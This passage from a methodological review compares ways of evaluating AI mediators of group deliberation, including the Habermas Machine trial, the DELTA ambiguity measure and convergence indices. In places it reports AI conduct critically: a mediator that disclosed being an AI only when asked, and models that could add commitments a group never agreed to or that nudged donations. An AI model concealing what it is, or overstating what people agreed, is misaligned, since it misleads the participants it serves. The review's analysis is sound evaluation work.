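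A weaker version of the claim still holds. Both judges rate the Schulze winner as more representative than the "be specific" statement and less actionable. But the specific statement's win rate is only 6 percentage points lower with the Claude judge, compared with 36 points lower with the other judge. A designer who trusted the Claude judge would probably accept a 6-point drop to raise actionability from 1.5 to 2.9.

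The full set of ten methods allows another rough check. If specificity generally reduced support, methods that scored higher on one measure would tend to score lower on the other. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about zero for the GPT judge and 0.44 for the Claude judge. This does not refute the claim, because poor methods that fail on both measures can hide a trade-off among the good ones. But the GPT judge gave nine of the ten methods an actionability score between 1.7 and 2.3, so the apparent trade-off depends almost entirely on one prompt.

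That prompt included a request for specific mechanisms, institutions and actions. The "strongest position" prompt included an instruction to avoid the middle ground, but its statements were no more actionable than the baseline's, so taking a side is evidently different from being specific about what should happen.

The comparison also can't show what happens when nobody discourages vagueness, because the baseline prompt already asked for a specific statement and the agents had instructions to rank vague statements low. The judges disagree too much for averaging to settle the matter, and no human participant rated any of the ten methods' statements, so it is safest to treat the trade-off as unproven.

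### Measuring ambiguity by applying the text

Rubrics judge how specific a text looks. Dong and colleagues instead measure whether people agree on what it would mean in practice. They call their measure DELTA, and it works like this:

1. Collect several statements on one topic and a set of cases to which they might apply.
2. Ask each rater two questions about every statement and case: does the statement permit this, and does it prohibit this?
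3. Combine the two answers into a verdict *x*. It is 1 if the rater thinks that the statement permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 for the reverse, and 0.5 if the rater answers yes to both questions or no to both.
4. Average the verdicts on each case, calculate the disagreement, and average that over all *m* cases.

$$\text{DELTA}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}4\,\bar x_j(1-\bar x_j)$$

Here *x̄*ⱼ is the average verdict on case *j*. If two raters' verdicts were drawn independently with that average, they would disagree with probability 2*x̄*ⱼ(1 − *x̄*ⱼ), which is at most one half. Doubling this probability gives a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split).

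Suppose ten people apply the statement "The council should close Market Street to traffic on Sundays":

| Case | Average verdict | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A commuter drives through at noon | 0 | 0 |
| An ambulance answers a call | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| A cyclist rides through | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| A resident drives to her own garage | 0.5 | 1 |

The DELTA score is the average of the last column, 0.5. If the text listed the exceptions, the score would be close to 0 even if half the raters hated the policy, because raters have to apply the text, not approve of it.

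DELTA has the advantage of not penalising generality, but it doesn't distinguish omission from ambiguity. One of the university speech policies in the test set is "The university affirms its commitment to truth." If every rater concluded that this neither permits nor prohibits a lecturer's social media post, every verdict would be 0.5 and the disagreement on that case would be 1, the maximum, even though the raters all read the policy the same way. The score also depends on the cases and raters, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

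For large datasets, the researchers replaced people with language models. GPT-5 generated the cases and the descriptions of 30 raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for each rater. To produce difficult cases, the researchers gave GPT-5 two statements at a time and had it write scenarios that complied with one but violated the other.

They compared this version with human judgements on 20 university speech policies, using 20 real controversies. Thirty Americans, split evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the human and simulated scores was 0.48, a moderate agreement on a single topic. Asking LLM judges to rate ambiguity directly did considerably worse.

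The direct ratings failed badly on a set of policies about replacing Australia's head of state, ranking them in nearly the reverse of DELTA's order. Half of the policies sounded vague but gave the simulated raters little to disagree about, and the other half sounded concrete but depended on contested terms. The researchers wrote the policies to mislead the direct ratings, so the result shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common.

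One of their prompts contains a more ordinary example, a rule that new commercial developments must have net-zero carbon emissions from the day they are completed. The rule specifies a standard and a date, so it would probably earn at least 2 points for specificity on the *Agora* rubric. But a developer and an environmental campaigner could disagree about whether carbon offsets count, or whether the rule covers tenants' emissions.

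### Do ambiguous statements win more support?

Dong and colleagues expected ambiguity to help people agree by postponing their disputes. They tested this on four public consultations on Polis, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about Austrian climate policy (energy, housing, and production and consumption). Each consultation had two opinion groups, and they measured cross-group support as the lower of the two groups' agreement rates.

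In the main analysis, ambiguity had no significant correlation with cross-group support in any of the four consultations. The analysis was then repeated with different cutoffs for the share of each group that had to respond to a statement before it counted. The energy consultation showed a negative rank correlation at every cutoff, which was statistically significant (between −0.14 and −0.30) for cutoffs from 10% to 40%. The other three showed no stable relationship. No consultation showed the stable positive correlation that would be expected if empty statements tended to win cross-group support.

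The Uber analysis's null result is weaker evidence than a negative result would be. The analysis covered 63 statements, so its 95% interval extends about 0.25 either side of the estimate and does not rule out a modest positive relationship. The researchers also scored machine translations of the comments and did not adjust for length or extreme language. Most importantly, the people who wrote the comments were not necessarily trying to please both sides, so the data may contain few examples of the skilfully vague statements a mediator could write.

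The Habermas Machine wrote its statements to win approval. Dong and colleagues scored the ambiguity of the winning statements on eight policy questions from the 2023 sessions with a representative British sample, then looked at 203 rounds in which participants had started on opposite sides. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people chose "strongly agree" and more chose "somewhat agree" or "neutral". The share who disagreed hardly changed, so there was no sign that ambiguity had won over opponents.

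A researcher who reports only the share of people who agree could miss this, because someone who moves from 7 to 5 still counts as a supporter even though the mean rating falls. However, the analysis includes only winning statements, so it omits any very ambiguous drafts that lost the vote.

It also relies on simulated raters, and nobody compared their judgements of these statements with those of real people. The model was given the question and the statements but was not told to imagine British people, and one rater it simulated for the question about reducing Britain's prison population was a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan.

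These findings are evidence against the idea that ambiguity generally increases support. A determined writer may still be able to use ambiguity to gain support, and the *Agora* interviews suggest that some will try. A support score alone would not reveal whether a writer had done this.

### Inventing the detail

Scoring specificity can instead encourage adding details that the group never discussed. *Habermolt* suggests that a designer who wants both qualities could have a model rewrite the most representative statement to be more specific. Suppose the neighbours agree on a Sunday closure and the model turns this into: "From 1 May, the council's transport committee must close Market Street on Sundays, fine drivers £70 and publish an independent audit within 30 days." The rewrite would score 3 for specificity and about 4 for actionability. Its DELTA score might also fall, because people can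 easily agree on what a £70 fine means. But the model added the date, the committee, the fine and the audit, and a scorer who sees only the finished text cannot know that.

Adding something new is not always a fault. In the compulsory voting round described in *habermas machine*, the first winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways of raising turnout without coercion, an idea no participant had suggested. Proposing options that the parties have missed is part of a mediator's job. Still, people who endorse a whole paragraph may not have noticed every commitment in it, or may have accepted one they disliked for the sake of the rest.

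A model can also overstate what people think. When users of the Habermolt site corrected the opinions that AI agents had written for them, they often softened absolute claims. "Essential infrastructure" became "supporting infrastructure", and "always expose" became "generally expose", with exceptions for national security. The site's prompt had told the agents not to hedge, which may have made the opinions less faithful to what users thought. These corrections come from only 12 exchanges.

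A writer can also raise a specificity score without inventing a policy, by being precise about things that don't matter. A statement could specify the colour of the barriers and the date of the annual report but leave open whether the street will close. The rubrics count parameters whether or not anyone disagreed about them.

A researcher can check for both problems by listing a statement's commitments, tracing each one to a participant's opinion or critique, and asking members to accept or reject any that the mediator added. The rewritten Market Street draft has five commitments: the start date, the responsible committee, the Sunday closure, the fine and the audit. If the neighbours accept only the closure, the researcher should score the statement on the closure alone, which lowers its specificity from 3 to 2.

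## Comparing AI statements with those of human mediators

A high endorsement rating means little unless we know how the same group would have rated another writer's statement. If the neighbours on Market Street give a machine's statement an average of 5.5, a person's statement might have received 4 or 6. Tessler and colleagues therefore tested the Habermas Machine against human mediators.

### The trial

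The experiment had 75 groups of six (439 people instead of the full 450). In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as the mediator, and the others wrote opinions as usual. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, which could raise their pay by about half.

Each group worked through four questions. For each question, members rated and ranked two statements, one from the machine and one from their human mediator.

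| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rankings that put the machine first | 56% | |
| Probability of preferring the machine, from the statistical model | 57.5% | 53.5% to 61.4% |
| Odds ratio for a higher endorsement rating | 1.36 | about 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Odds ratio for a higher quality rating | 1.54 | about 1.3 to 1.8 |

(The intervals for the odds ratios follow from the published standard errors.)

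Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 70% of members would rate the human mediator's statement 5 or above, so the odds are 2.33. Multiplying those odds by 1.36 gives 3.17, which means about 76% would rate the machine's statement that highly. The same calculation for quality gives 78%.

Participants still preferred the human mediator's statement 44% of the time, which is an average of 2.2 members in a group of five. If each member chose independently with that probability, most of the group would prefer the human statement in about 39% of rounds. If the members of a group always chose alike, the figure would be 44%. In either case, a group that always used the machine's statement would often be using the one that most members liked less.

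The 56% is a share of rankings, and each person ranked statements in up to four rounds. Zaghouani reports it as "more than 56% of participants", which is a different claim. If everyone preferred the AI statement in two or three of their four rounds, the share of rankings could be 56% even though no participant always preferred the AI or the human mediator.

### Was it a fair contest?

Tessler and colleagues describe the human mediators as "nonprofessional", while the explainer *habermas machine* calls them untrained and notes that they came from the same pool as the other participants. The two accounts are compatible if their training only prepared them for this one task. The mediators were also chosen at random, which a real group is unlikely to do. The trial therefore estimates how well an average online volunteer mediates, and the best of the 75 may have beaten the machine regularly.

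The machine also had more attempts, because it chose each statement from 16 drafts, while the mediator submitted only one. A group without a machine could similarly have all five members write a draft and then vote, which would be harder to beat than one randomly chosen mediator.

Neither the machine nor the human mediators received critiques. This may have disadvantaged the machine, since participants in the other experiments usually preferred its revised statements. But critiques would also help human mediators, and might help them more than the machine if they had misunderstood someone's opinion. The trial compares only first attempts, so it doesn't show whose statements participants would prefer after a revision.

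The machine's statements were about a fifth longer than the human mediators', which worked in the machine's favour. The researchers had expected this and used several pilot tests to find ways to get the mediators to write more. When they adjusted for the remaining difference, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. In the main article they report this adjustment only for endorsement, but length also affected the rankings, so part of the 56% may come from length. The adjustment could also remove too much. If a statement is longer because it addresses one more member's concern, the extra words are part of what makes it better.

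The most basic difference between the machine and the human mediators is practice. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine on data from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who had discussed 1,630 questions and judged the statements. A human mediator had only the instructions and four rounds. The bonus gave the mediators the same goal as the machine, which was to write the statement that the group would prefer, and the trial scored both on this. But only the machine had learned from thousands of examples of what groups prefer. A professional mediator might care more about whether the parties understood one another or would keep to the agreement, but neither counted towards the score.

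Despite these caveats, the machine outperformed motivated amateurs at writing text that a group endorses, and the length adjustment deals with the most obvious alternative explanation. But the advantage is small enough that a few changes to the conditions could plausibly erase it.

### Speed and scale

Tessler and colleagues see the main opportunity in deliberation that is "time-efficient, fair, and scalable", a point they repeat in their 2026 paper, and they don't rest their case on the machine being a better writer. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators took several minutes.

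In a group of five, saving a few minutes is only a convenience, because a round takes about 15 minutes anyway. Speed matters much more in large groups. A thousand opinions of average length come to 65,000 words, and a person reading 240 words a minute would need about four and a half hours to read them. The researchers point out that Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, could take in a thousand opinions at once.

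On this reply, a machine that only matches a human mediator in quality would still be worth having if it is faster and cheaper. But the argument only holds for large groups if the machine's statements still reflect the participants' opinions, which the trial didn't test. The experiments had at most five people contributing opinions, and a model that can take in a thousand opinions won't necessarily write a statement that reflects them. With a thousand participants, the realistic human alternative would also be a team of analysts with a week to work, rather than one volunteer with a few minutes.

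### What each baseline can show

A baseline is whatever an experimenter compares the new system with, and each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own opinions | Does a new text beat the best one that a member has already written? | In 2022, people preferred their favourite machine draft to their favourite opinion 65% of the time |
| Amateur mediator | Does the machine write better than an ordinary person? | 56% to 44% for the machine |
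| Professional mediator | Could the machine do an expert's job? | No trial of group statements |
| Simply prompted model | Is special training worth the trouble? | The trained system won more than 70% of the time in 2022 |
| No mediator or facilitator | Is it better than leaving the group alone? | No significant gain in consensus in the charity experiment |

Of the baselines, the prompted model has changed most since 2022, because anyone can now paste five opinions into a far better chatbot. Tessler and colleagues report that their system was "more performant" than a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, but according to the explainer *habermas machine*, they tested how well each system predicted participants' rankings. Gemini did better than chance but significantly worse than the much smaller reward model. This is a good reason to train the part of the system that predicts votes, but it isn't evidence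 about which system writes better statements, because a model can be poor at predicting five people's rankings and still write a paragraph that all five like.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that the machine's elaborate procedure always helps. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to compare a Habermas-style election with "best-of-N", which generates several drafts and keeps the one with the best score. Best-of-N did better on an automated measure at every number of drafts, and the Habermas-style method showed no clear improvement between one draft and 50. Language models supplied the scores, so the result is weak evidence of what group members would prefer.

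Many newer studies compare one AI facilitator with another. A Dutch study of climate policy discussions, *Consensus or Diversity?*, used an AI that summarises and seeks common ground as its control condition. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model develop its own rules for facilitating and compared it with "expert facilitators", which were also language models following prompts written by the researchers, not human professionals. The self-taught facilitator used 29% fewer words, and its groups reported less friction. However, the two sets of groups took part in separate studies, so the groups themselves may have differed.

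### Amateurs may be a low bar

An AI that outperforms amateur mediators is impressive only if those mediators help. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that can test this, because it included an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. In it, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball shirt, and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. They argued about a refund, two bad reviews and an apology. The human mediators were crowd workers, and the AI mediator used two versions of GPT-5, one to decide when to step in and one to write the messages.

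| Condition | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58% |

Disputes with a human mediator failed slightly more often than those with no mediator, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The 95% interval for the 11-point gap between the AI and human mediators runs from roughly 30 points in the AI's favour to 8 points in the humans' favour. The study can't show that amateur mediators do harm, but it provides no evidence that they help people reach a deal. If the same were true of writing consensus statements, an AI could do better than an amateur mediator without being any better than no mediator.

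The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who tended to say only that both sides would have to compromise. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI stepped in, but another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's. Hale and Gratch recommend testing such systems against trained mediators before using them in serious disputes.

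### The missing trial with professionals

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared AI-written consensus statements with those by professional mediators. The closest study, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), examined preparation for a negotiation. Bergen and Kraus asked 38 students to imagine a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. To prepare, 20 talked to a system built on GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional.

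Trust in the mediator rose by about 0.65 points on a 5-point scale in both conditions, and confidence in a good outcome rose by 0.7 to 0.8. The researchers call the results "broadly comparable", but they tested whether each condition improved, not whether the two differed. With about 20 people in each condition, a sizeable difference could go unnoticed. The system was better than the professionals at inferring what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95.

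The AI's messages contained affirming remarks about twice as often as the professionals' (36.6% against 18.9%). After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, whereas those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important. This could mean the AI's encouragement made students less willing to give way. A revised version of the AI affirmed people less often, but the rise in trust was smaller and no longer statistically significant. So the professionals may have helped in a way that a measure of trust alone would miss. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation took place, so the study can't show whether either kind of preparation led to better agreements.

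More evidence may come from Finland. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a spring 2026 experiment there with about 400 university students. The experiment varies whether groups use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to integrate different viewpoints. Participants then judge the quality of what their group produced. The published abstract gives no results. Even positive results would not show how AI compares with professional mediators, because the experiment tests AI as an aid to student groups.

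### A facilitator or none

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* compared AI facilitation with discussion without a facilitator. Its main comparison involved 675 people in 225 groups. Each group did the charity task three times in random order, once without a facilitator and once with each of two facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One facilitator summarised the discussion, while the other looked for common problems, such as agreeing too early, and asked questions. The groups' decisions helped determine how the researchers distributed real donations.

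Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. The task left little room for improvement, because the median consensus score after discussion was already 91 out of 100 in the first round. The researchers had also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the donations, which gave people a reason to agree with or without a facilitator. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about groups with serious conflicts, although short meetings between people who broadly agree are common.

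Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator when they compared the three rounds at the end. Many said that it made the discussion more inclusive, but the records don't support this. Group members' shares of the turns were about as unequal with a facilitator as without one, and each group sent a total of 14 messages per discussion instead of 15. The ratings that people gave straight after each round didn't show a preference for a facilitator either. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions, and people felt slightly more heard without a facilitator (4.5 against 4.4). The researchers suggest that novelty may explain part of the preference.

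The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The researchers found these shifts in an exploratory analysis of nine charities, but the results would remain significant after a correction for testing several (p < 0.001). After reading the transcripts, they think the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more legitimate by repeating them. A consensus score can't detect these shifts, because three people who all move in the same direction can agree as closely as before.

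This gap between preference and achievement matters for the mediator trial, whose main result is also about preference. Members can prefer the machine's text without gaining more from it, and Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds that human mediators won.

The charity experiment had no human facilitator. The researchers explain that hardly anyone would pay a professional to run a five-minute meeting, and that differences between human facilitators would have made the AI versions harder to compare. These reasons are sensible, but without a human facilitator the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better, as the researchers acknowledge.

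### What a fair trial would hold equal

To find out who writes the better consensus statement, an experimenter would need to give the machine and the professional the same conditions:

- Both work from the same opinions, and either both or neither may ask the members follow-up questions.
- Both may write the same number of drafts, with the same method for choosing among them.
- Both receive the members' critiques and revise once.
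- Both keep to the same word limit, so that nobody has to adjust for length afterwards.
- Both know how the experimenter will score the statements, and the professional can study examples that earlier groups rated.
- The members don't know who wrote which statement.

The last condition is easy to neglect. In a survey experiment for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people who read about AI-run deliberation expected it to be of lower quality than human-run deliberation and were less willing to take part. The letter that MINT Research summarises raises the opposite possibility, that a machine seems objective and gains unearned trust. An experimenter can't assume that these effects cancel out. To address this, Bergen and Kraus instructed their system to introduce itself as a mediator and disclose that it was an AI only if someone asked. It would be more open to tell members that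 a person or a machine may have written each statement, and to reveal which at the end.

The trial would also need several professional mediators, because a comparison with only one would mostly measure that person's skill. The Habermas Machine protocol limits the cost because the mediator never meets the group, so 20 professionals writing 15 statements each would match the 300 rounds of the original trial. Some groups should have no mediator, to show whether AI or human mediators help.

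A trial that allows only written opinions puts the human mediator at a disadvantage, because much of a mediator's skill lies in talking to people. A good mediator might ask the opponents on Market Street why they fear for the shops, and learn that they are mainly worried about Sunday deliveries, which nobody had written down. If a council wants to know which service to buy, the experimenter should let the mediator and the machine each work in their usual way, record what each costs, and compare what the groups agreed and whether they still stand by it some months later.

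## Measuring whether opinions moved closer together

Endorsement ratings, rankings and comparisons with human mediators are all ways to evaluate a text. To measure whether members' opinions moved closer together, experimenters compare their ratings of the position statement before and after deliberation. The common ways of comparing these ratings can lead to opposite conclusions, because "closer" can mean that more members are on the same side or that their ratings are less far apart.

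### Two groups of neighbours

Suppose two groups of five neighbours rate the claim "The council should close Market Street to cars" on a 7-point scale, where 4 is neutral.

In the first group, the ratings go from 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 to 7, 7, 5, 5 and 1. One of the two opponents changes sides and the other becomes more opposed, while two of the three supporters become much firmer. In the second group, the ratings go from 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 to 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3. Everyone moves two points towards the middle, but nobody changes sides.

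The first group converged if we measure convergence by votes, because its majority grew from three to two to four to one. But whoever chairs the next meeting would probably prefer the second group.

The group agreement index, which Tessler and colleagues used, takes the councillor's view. It is the absolute difference between the percentages of the group on the two sides:

$$G=100\times\frac{|n_{\text{agree}}-n_{\text{disagree}}|}{n}$$

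Here *n* is the size of the group, and the other two numbers are how many members rate the claim above 4 and how many rate it below 4. The index rises from 20 to 60 in the first group and stays at 20 in the second.

The other measures deal with distances. Variance adds up the squared distances between each rating and the group's mean:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

It rises from 1.2 to 6 in the first group and falls from 10.8 to 1.2 in the second. (Some researchers divide by *n* instead of *n* − 1, which turns 1.2 into 0.96. With groups this small, they need to say which they did.)

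The range is the distance between the two most extreme members:

$$R=\max_i x_i-\min_i x_i$$

It goes from 2 to 6 in the first group and from 6 to 2 in the second.

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of research on how opinions change in groups, give a version that allows comparisons between scales of different lengths:

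$$D=\frac{2}{L}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

*L* is the distance between the two ends of the scale, which is 6 here. *D* is 0 when everyone gives the same rating and 1 when half the group is at each end.

### Van der Eijk's agreement index

Variance and standard deviation measure distance from the mean, which may be an answer that hardly anyone gave. In *User-written Stata Program*, Ecker (2010) gives an example of 1,001 ratings on a 7-point scale with a mean of 5.1. Only 57 people chose 5, while 399 chose 7 and 159 chose 2.

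The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed a measure that doesn't use the mean, in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (2001). The original purpose was to measure how far people agree about where a political party stands. The calculation goes like this:

1. Count how many people gave each answer.
2. Split the people into layers. The first layer takes an equal number from every answer that anyone gave, as many as the least popular of those answers has. Repeat with the people who are left.
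3. Score each layer according to how many answers it covers and whether there are gaps between them.
4. Average the scores, weighting each layer by its share of the people.

For a layer that covers *S* of the *K* answers on the scale, Ecker gives the score as

$$A_{\text{layer}}=U\left(1-\frac{S-1}{K-1}\right),\qquad U=\frac{(K-2)\,T_U-(K-1)\,T_D}{(K-2)(T_U+T_D)}$$

*U* measures whether the layer has a single peak. The calculation uses every set of three answers, in scale order, where the layer covers exactly two. If the middle answer is missing, the set has a gap and adds one to *T*_D. Otherwise, it adds one to *T*_U. A layer with only one answer scores 1, and a layer that covers every answer scores 0.

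For example, five people might give the ratings 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3. The first layer has two people at 3 and two at 5. One set of three answers (3, 4, 5) has a gap, and the four sets that combine 3 and 5 with 1, 2, 6 or 7 do not. So *U* is (5 × 4 − 6 × 1) ÷ 25, or 0.56, and the layer scores 0.47. The second layer has the remaining person at 5 and scores 1. Weighting the layers by four-fifths and one-fifth gives an index of 0.57.

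In *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt*, Ruedin (2023) explains that the index is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, 0 when people spread evenly over all the answers, and −1 when half the group is at each end of the scale. Five people can't split in half, so even a group at 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1 scores only −0.60.

Ruedin also warns that the program's input must include the answers that nobody gave. This matters a great deal for small groups, because five people always leave at least two of the seven answers empty. The ratings 7, 7, 5, 5 and 1 score 0.00, but a program that drops the four empty answers treats 1, 5 and 7 as adjacent and returns 0.20.

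### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | First group | Second group | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group agreement index | 20 → 60 | 20 → 20 | How strongly members agree or disagree |
| Variance | 1.2 → 6 | 10.8 → 1.2 | Which side of neutral members are on |
| Range | 2 → 6 | 6 → 2 | Everyone between the two most extreme members |
| Normalised standard deviation | 0.33 → 0.73 | 0.98 → 0.33 | Which side of neutral members are on |
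| Van der Eijk's index | 0.57 → 0.00 | −0.60 → 0.57 | Which answers are the popular ones |

For each group, the last four measures lead to the same conclusion, and the group agreement index leads to a different one. A higher score means more agreement on the first and last measures, and less agreement on the other three. A researcher who wanted to report convergence could find a measure that showed it in either group, which is a good reason to name the main measure before collecting the data. Tessler and colleagues did this by registering their primary analyses in advance.

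Because variance squares each rating's distance from the mean, one person can dominate it. In the first group's final ratings, the squared distances add up to 24, and the remaining opponent accounts for 16 of that. If that person had stayed at 3, the variance would have risen to 2.8 instead of 6. The range depends even more on individuals, since ratings of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 have the same range as ratings of 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1.

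None of the five measures tracks who holds which opinion. If a supporter at 6 and an opponent at 2 persuaded each other and swapped ratings, all five would stay the same, and a researcher would need something like a rank correlation to detect the change. The measures also don't record whether the group has moved as a whole. If five people all went from 2 to 6, their opinions would have changed a lot but would be no closer together.

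### Neutral answers and small groups

In Tessler and colleagues' summary of the scale, a group with four members on one side and one neutral member scores 80, not 100, so neutral members count towards the size of the group. In a group split three to two, the index rises from 20 to 40 if one minority member becomes neutral, and to 60 if that member joins the majority.

Leaving neutral members out would make the index erratic. A group with one person at 5 and four at 4 would score 100 because of one mild opinion. But when neutral members are included, a group in which everyone answers 4 oddly scores 0, the same as a group with two supporters, two opponents and one neutral member. Variance is also 0 when everyone answers 4, but a variance of 0 means that the members agree exactly.

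Starnini and colleagues think that when people can give neutral answers, there is no single way to define which group has the most consensus. In their example, one population has 85% on one side and 15% on the other, while another has 80% neutral and 10% on each side. The group agreement index is 70 for the first and 0 for the second, but the second has the lower variance, so its opinions are closer together by that measure. Which population has more consensus depends on how the result will be used. A council that has to decide tomorrow could follow the 85% majority in the first population, but the second has no majority for either side.

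The wording of the position statement also changes where the neutral line falls. Five neighbours who split three to two on closing the street completely might all support closing it on Sundays, so an experimenter could get an index of 20 or 100 from the same people by choosing which proposal to ask about.

The index is coarse in small groups. A group of five with no neutral members can score only 20, 60 or 100, so one person changing sides can move it by 40 points. Range tends to grow with group size, so researchers should not compare ranges between experiments with different group sizes. If people picked answers on a 7-point scale at random, the average range would be about 3.4 in groups of three and 4.5 in groups of five.

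### The Habermas Machine groups

Tessler and colleagues calculated the index for their three main cohorts, the 349 groups that also chose between first and revised statements.

| Cohort | Average rise in the group agreement index | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 points | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| 2 | 9.3 points | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| 3 | 5.9 points | 2.2 to 9.6 |

The intervals follow from the published standard errors. The rise averages about 8 points and appears in all three cohorts, so chance is a poor explanation. Determining whether the mediation caused it requires a control group.

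Eight points is a modest shift. It would result if one opponent joined the majority in every fifth round and nobody else changed sides. In practice, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The share of unanimous groups shows a larger increase, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort. A group counted as unanimous if every member was on the same side of the position statement, however mildly. Both measures largely reflect the same change. If each newly unanimous group had started with a single dissenter, those groups alone would account for about 6 of the cohort's 8.6 points.

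Tessler and colleagues describe this result as convergence, but the index can't show that opinions became less spread out. In the first group of neighbours, it rose 40 points while the variance grew fivefold. The main article reports that ratings shifted towards the majority's side, but not how their variance or range changed. A supporter whose rating rises from 5 to 7 also contributes to that shift, and may widen the spread.

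The more a participant endorsed the group statement, the more the others' initial ratings influenced that participant's final rating. This is better evidence that people moved towards one another, but it is still indirect. The ratings are public, so comparing the variance of the initial and final ratings would settle whether opinions converged.

The participants' own accounts seem to tell a different story from the index:

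| Answer in the survey after each round | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| View moved "closer to the group opinion" | 30.1% |
| No change | 60.3% |
| View moved in some other way | 4.6% |

In a group of five, 30.1% is about one and a half people per round, far more than the net fifth of a person that the index implies. Both figures can be right because the index counts only net changes of side. Someone who goes from 7 to 5 has moved closer to a divided group without changing sides, so the index doesn't count the move. People who cross in opposite directions also cancel each other out.

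The survey also asks people to judge their own change just after reading a statement meant to unite them, so some may report movement out of politeness. The position ratings don't require anyone to remember or explain a change. They are better evidence of the size of a change. The survey is useful for learning whether people noticed a change, and most of the time they didn't.

The result can also depend on whether the researcher calculates the index within each group or across the whole sample. In Tessler and colleagues' representative sample, the index again rose within groups. On one of the nine questions, whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, support across the whole sample rose from 39% to 51%. If everyone else was opposed, the index for the whole sample would have fallen from 22 to 2, because the net shift toward support would have left the sample almost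 evenly split.

### Ranges in three-person discussions

Li and colleagues used the range in their experiment on whether talking to a chatbot beforehand improves a group discussion. The 391 groups discussed work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or federal funding for public broadcasters.

| Preparation | Change in range during the discussion, on a 7-point scale |
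|---|---|
| Unrelated video | −0.37 |
| Written prompts | −0.45 |
| Chatbot | −0.56 |

The ranges narrowed in all three conditions by amounts that chance would not easily explain. There is much weaker evidence that the chatbot increased the narrowing. The p-value for the video groups (0.008) implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the chatbot groups' figure is about as uncertain, the difference of 0.19 between the two groups' figures is no larger than its standard error.

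The starting point also matters. Li and colleagues measured the change in range from after the preparation to after the discussion, but chatbot users had already moved by an average of 0.42 points during the preparation, compared with 0.24 for those who watched the video. People who answered the written prompts had become slightly more extreme than the video watchers, which may have given their groups more room to narrow. Measuring the change in range from the first ratings would show whether the whole session brought people closer together.

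Over the whole session, individuals moved by almost the same amount on average in every condition, between 0.73 and 0.79 points. But this figure averages absolute changes, so movement away from the group counts the same as movement towards it. The average member moves 1.6 points in the first group of neighbours and 2 points in the second, but only the second group's range shrinks.

Li and colleagues do not treat a change of opinion as good or bad in itself. Someone could arrive at the same new rating by weighing other people's reasons or by being steered by an AI. This position is sensible and applies to convergence as well.

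In 88 of the 391 groups that Li and colleagues studied, nobody started with an opposing view. These one-sided groups are a practical reason for caution because they became more extreme during the discussion. Their extremeness, measured as distance from neutral on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.08 to 2.39. It barely changed in the groups with members on both sides (1.92 to 1.96).

A one-sided group can therefore converge by becoming more extreme. If three people go from 5, 6 and 7 to 7, 7 and 7, their range falls from 2 to 0 while their average distance from neutral rises from 2 to 3. The range alone would make this look like a success. Reporting the average distance from neutral alongside it requires no additional ratings.

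### A public meeting in Taipei

Most of these experiments recruit paid participants online, but Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, report before-and-after votes from a real public consultation. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process started in 2014 that brings citizens, experts and officials together to discuss new laws.

In December 2024, 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop on regulating AI. They discussed five statements that had divided 104 people in an earlier online vote on Polis. Before and after discussing each statement, they rated it from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

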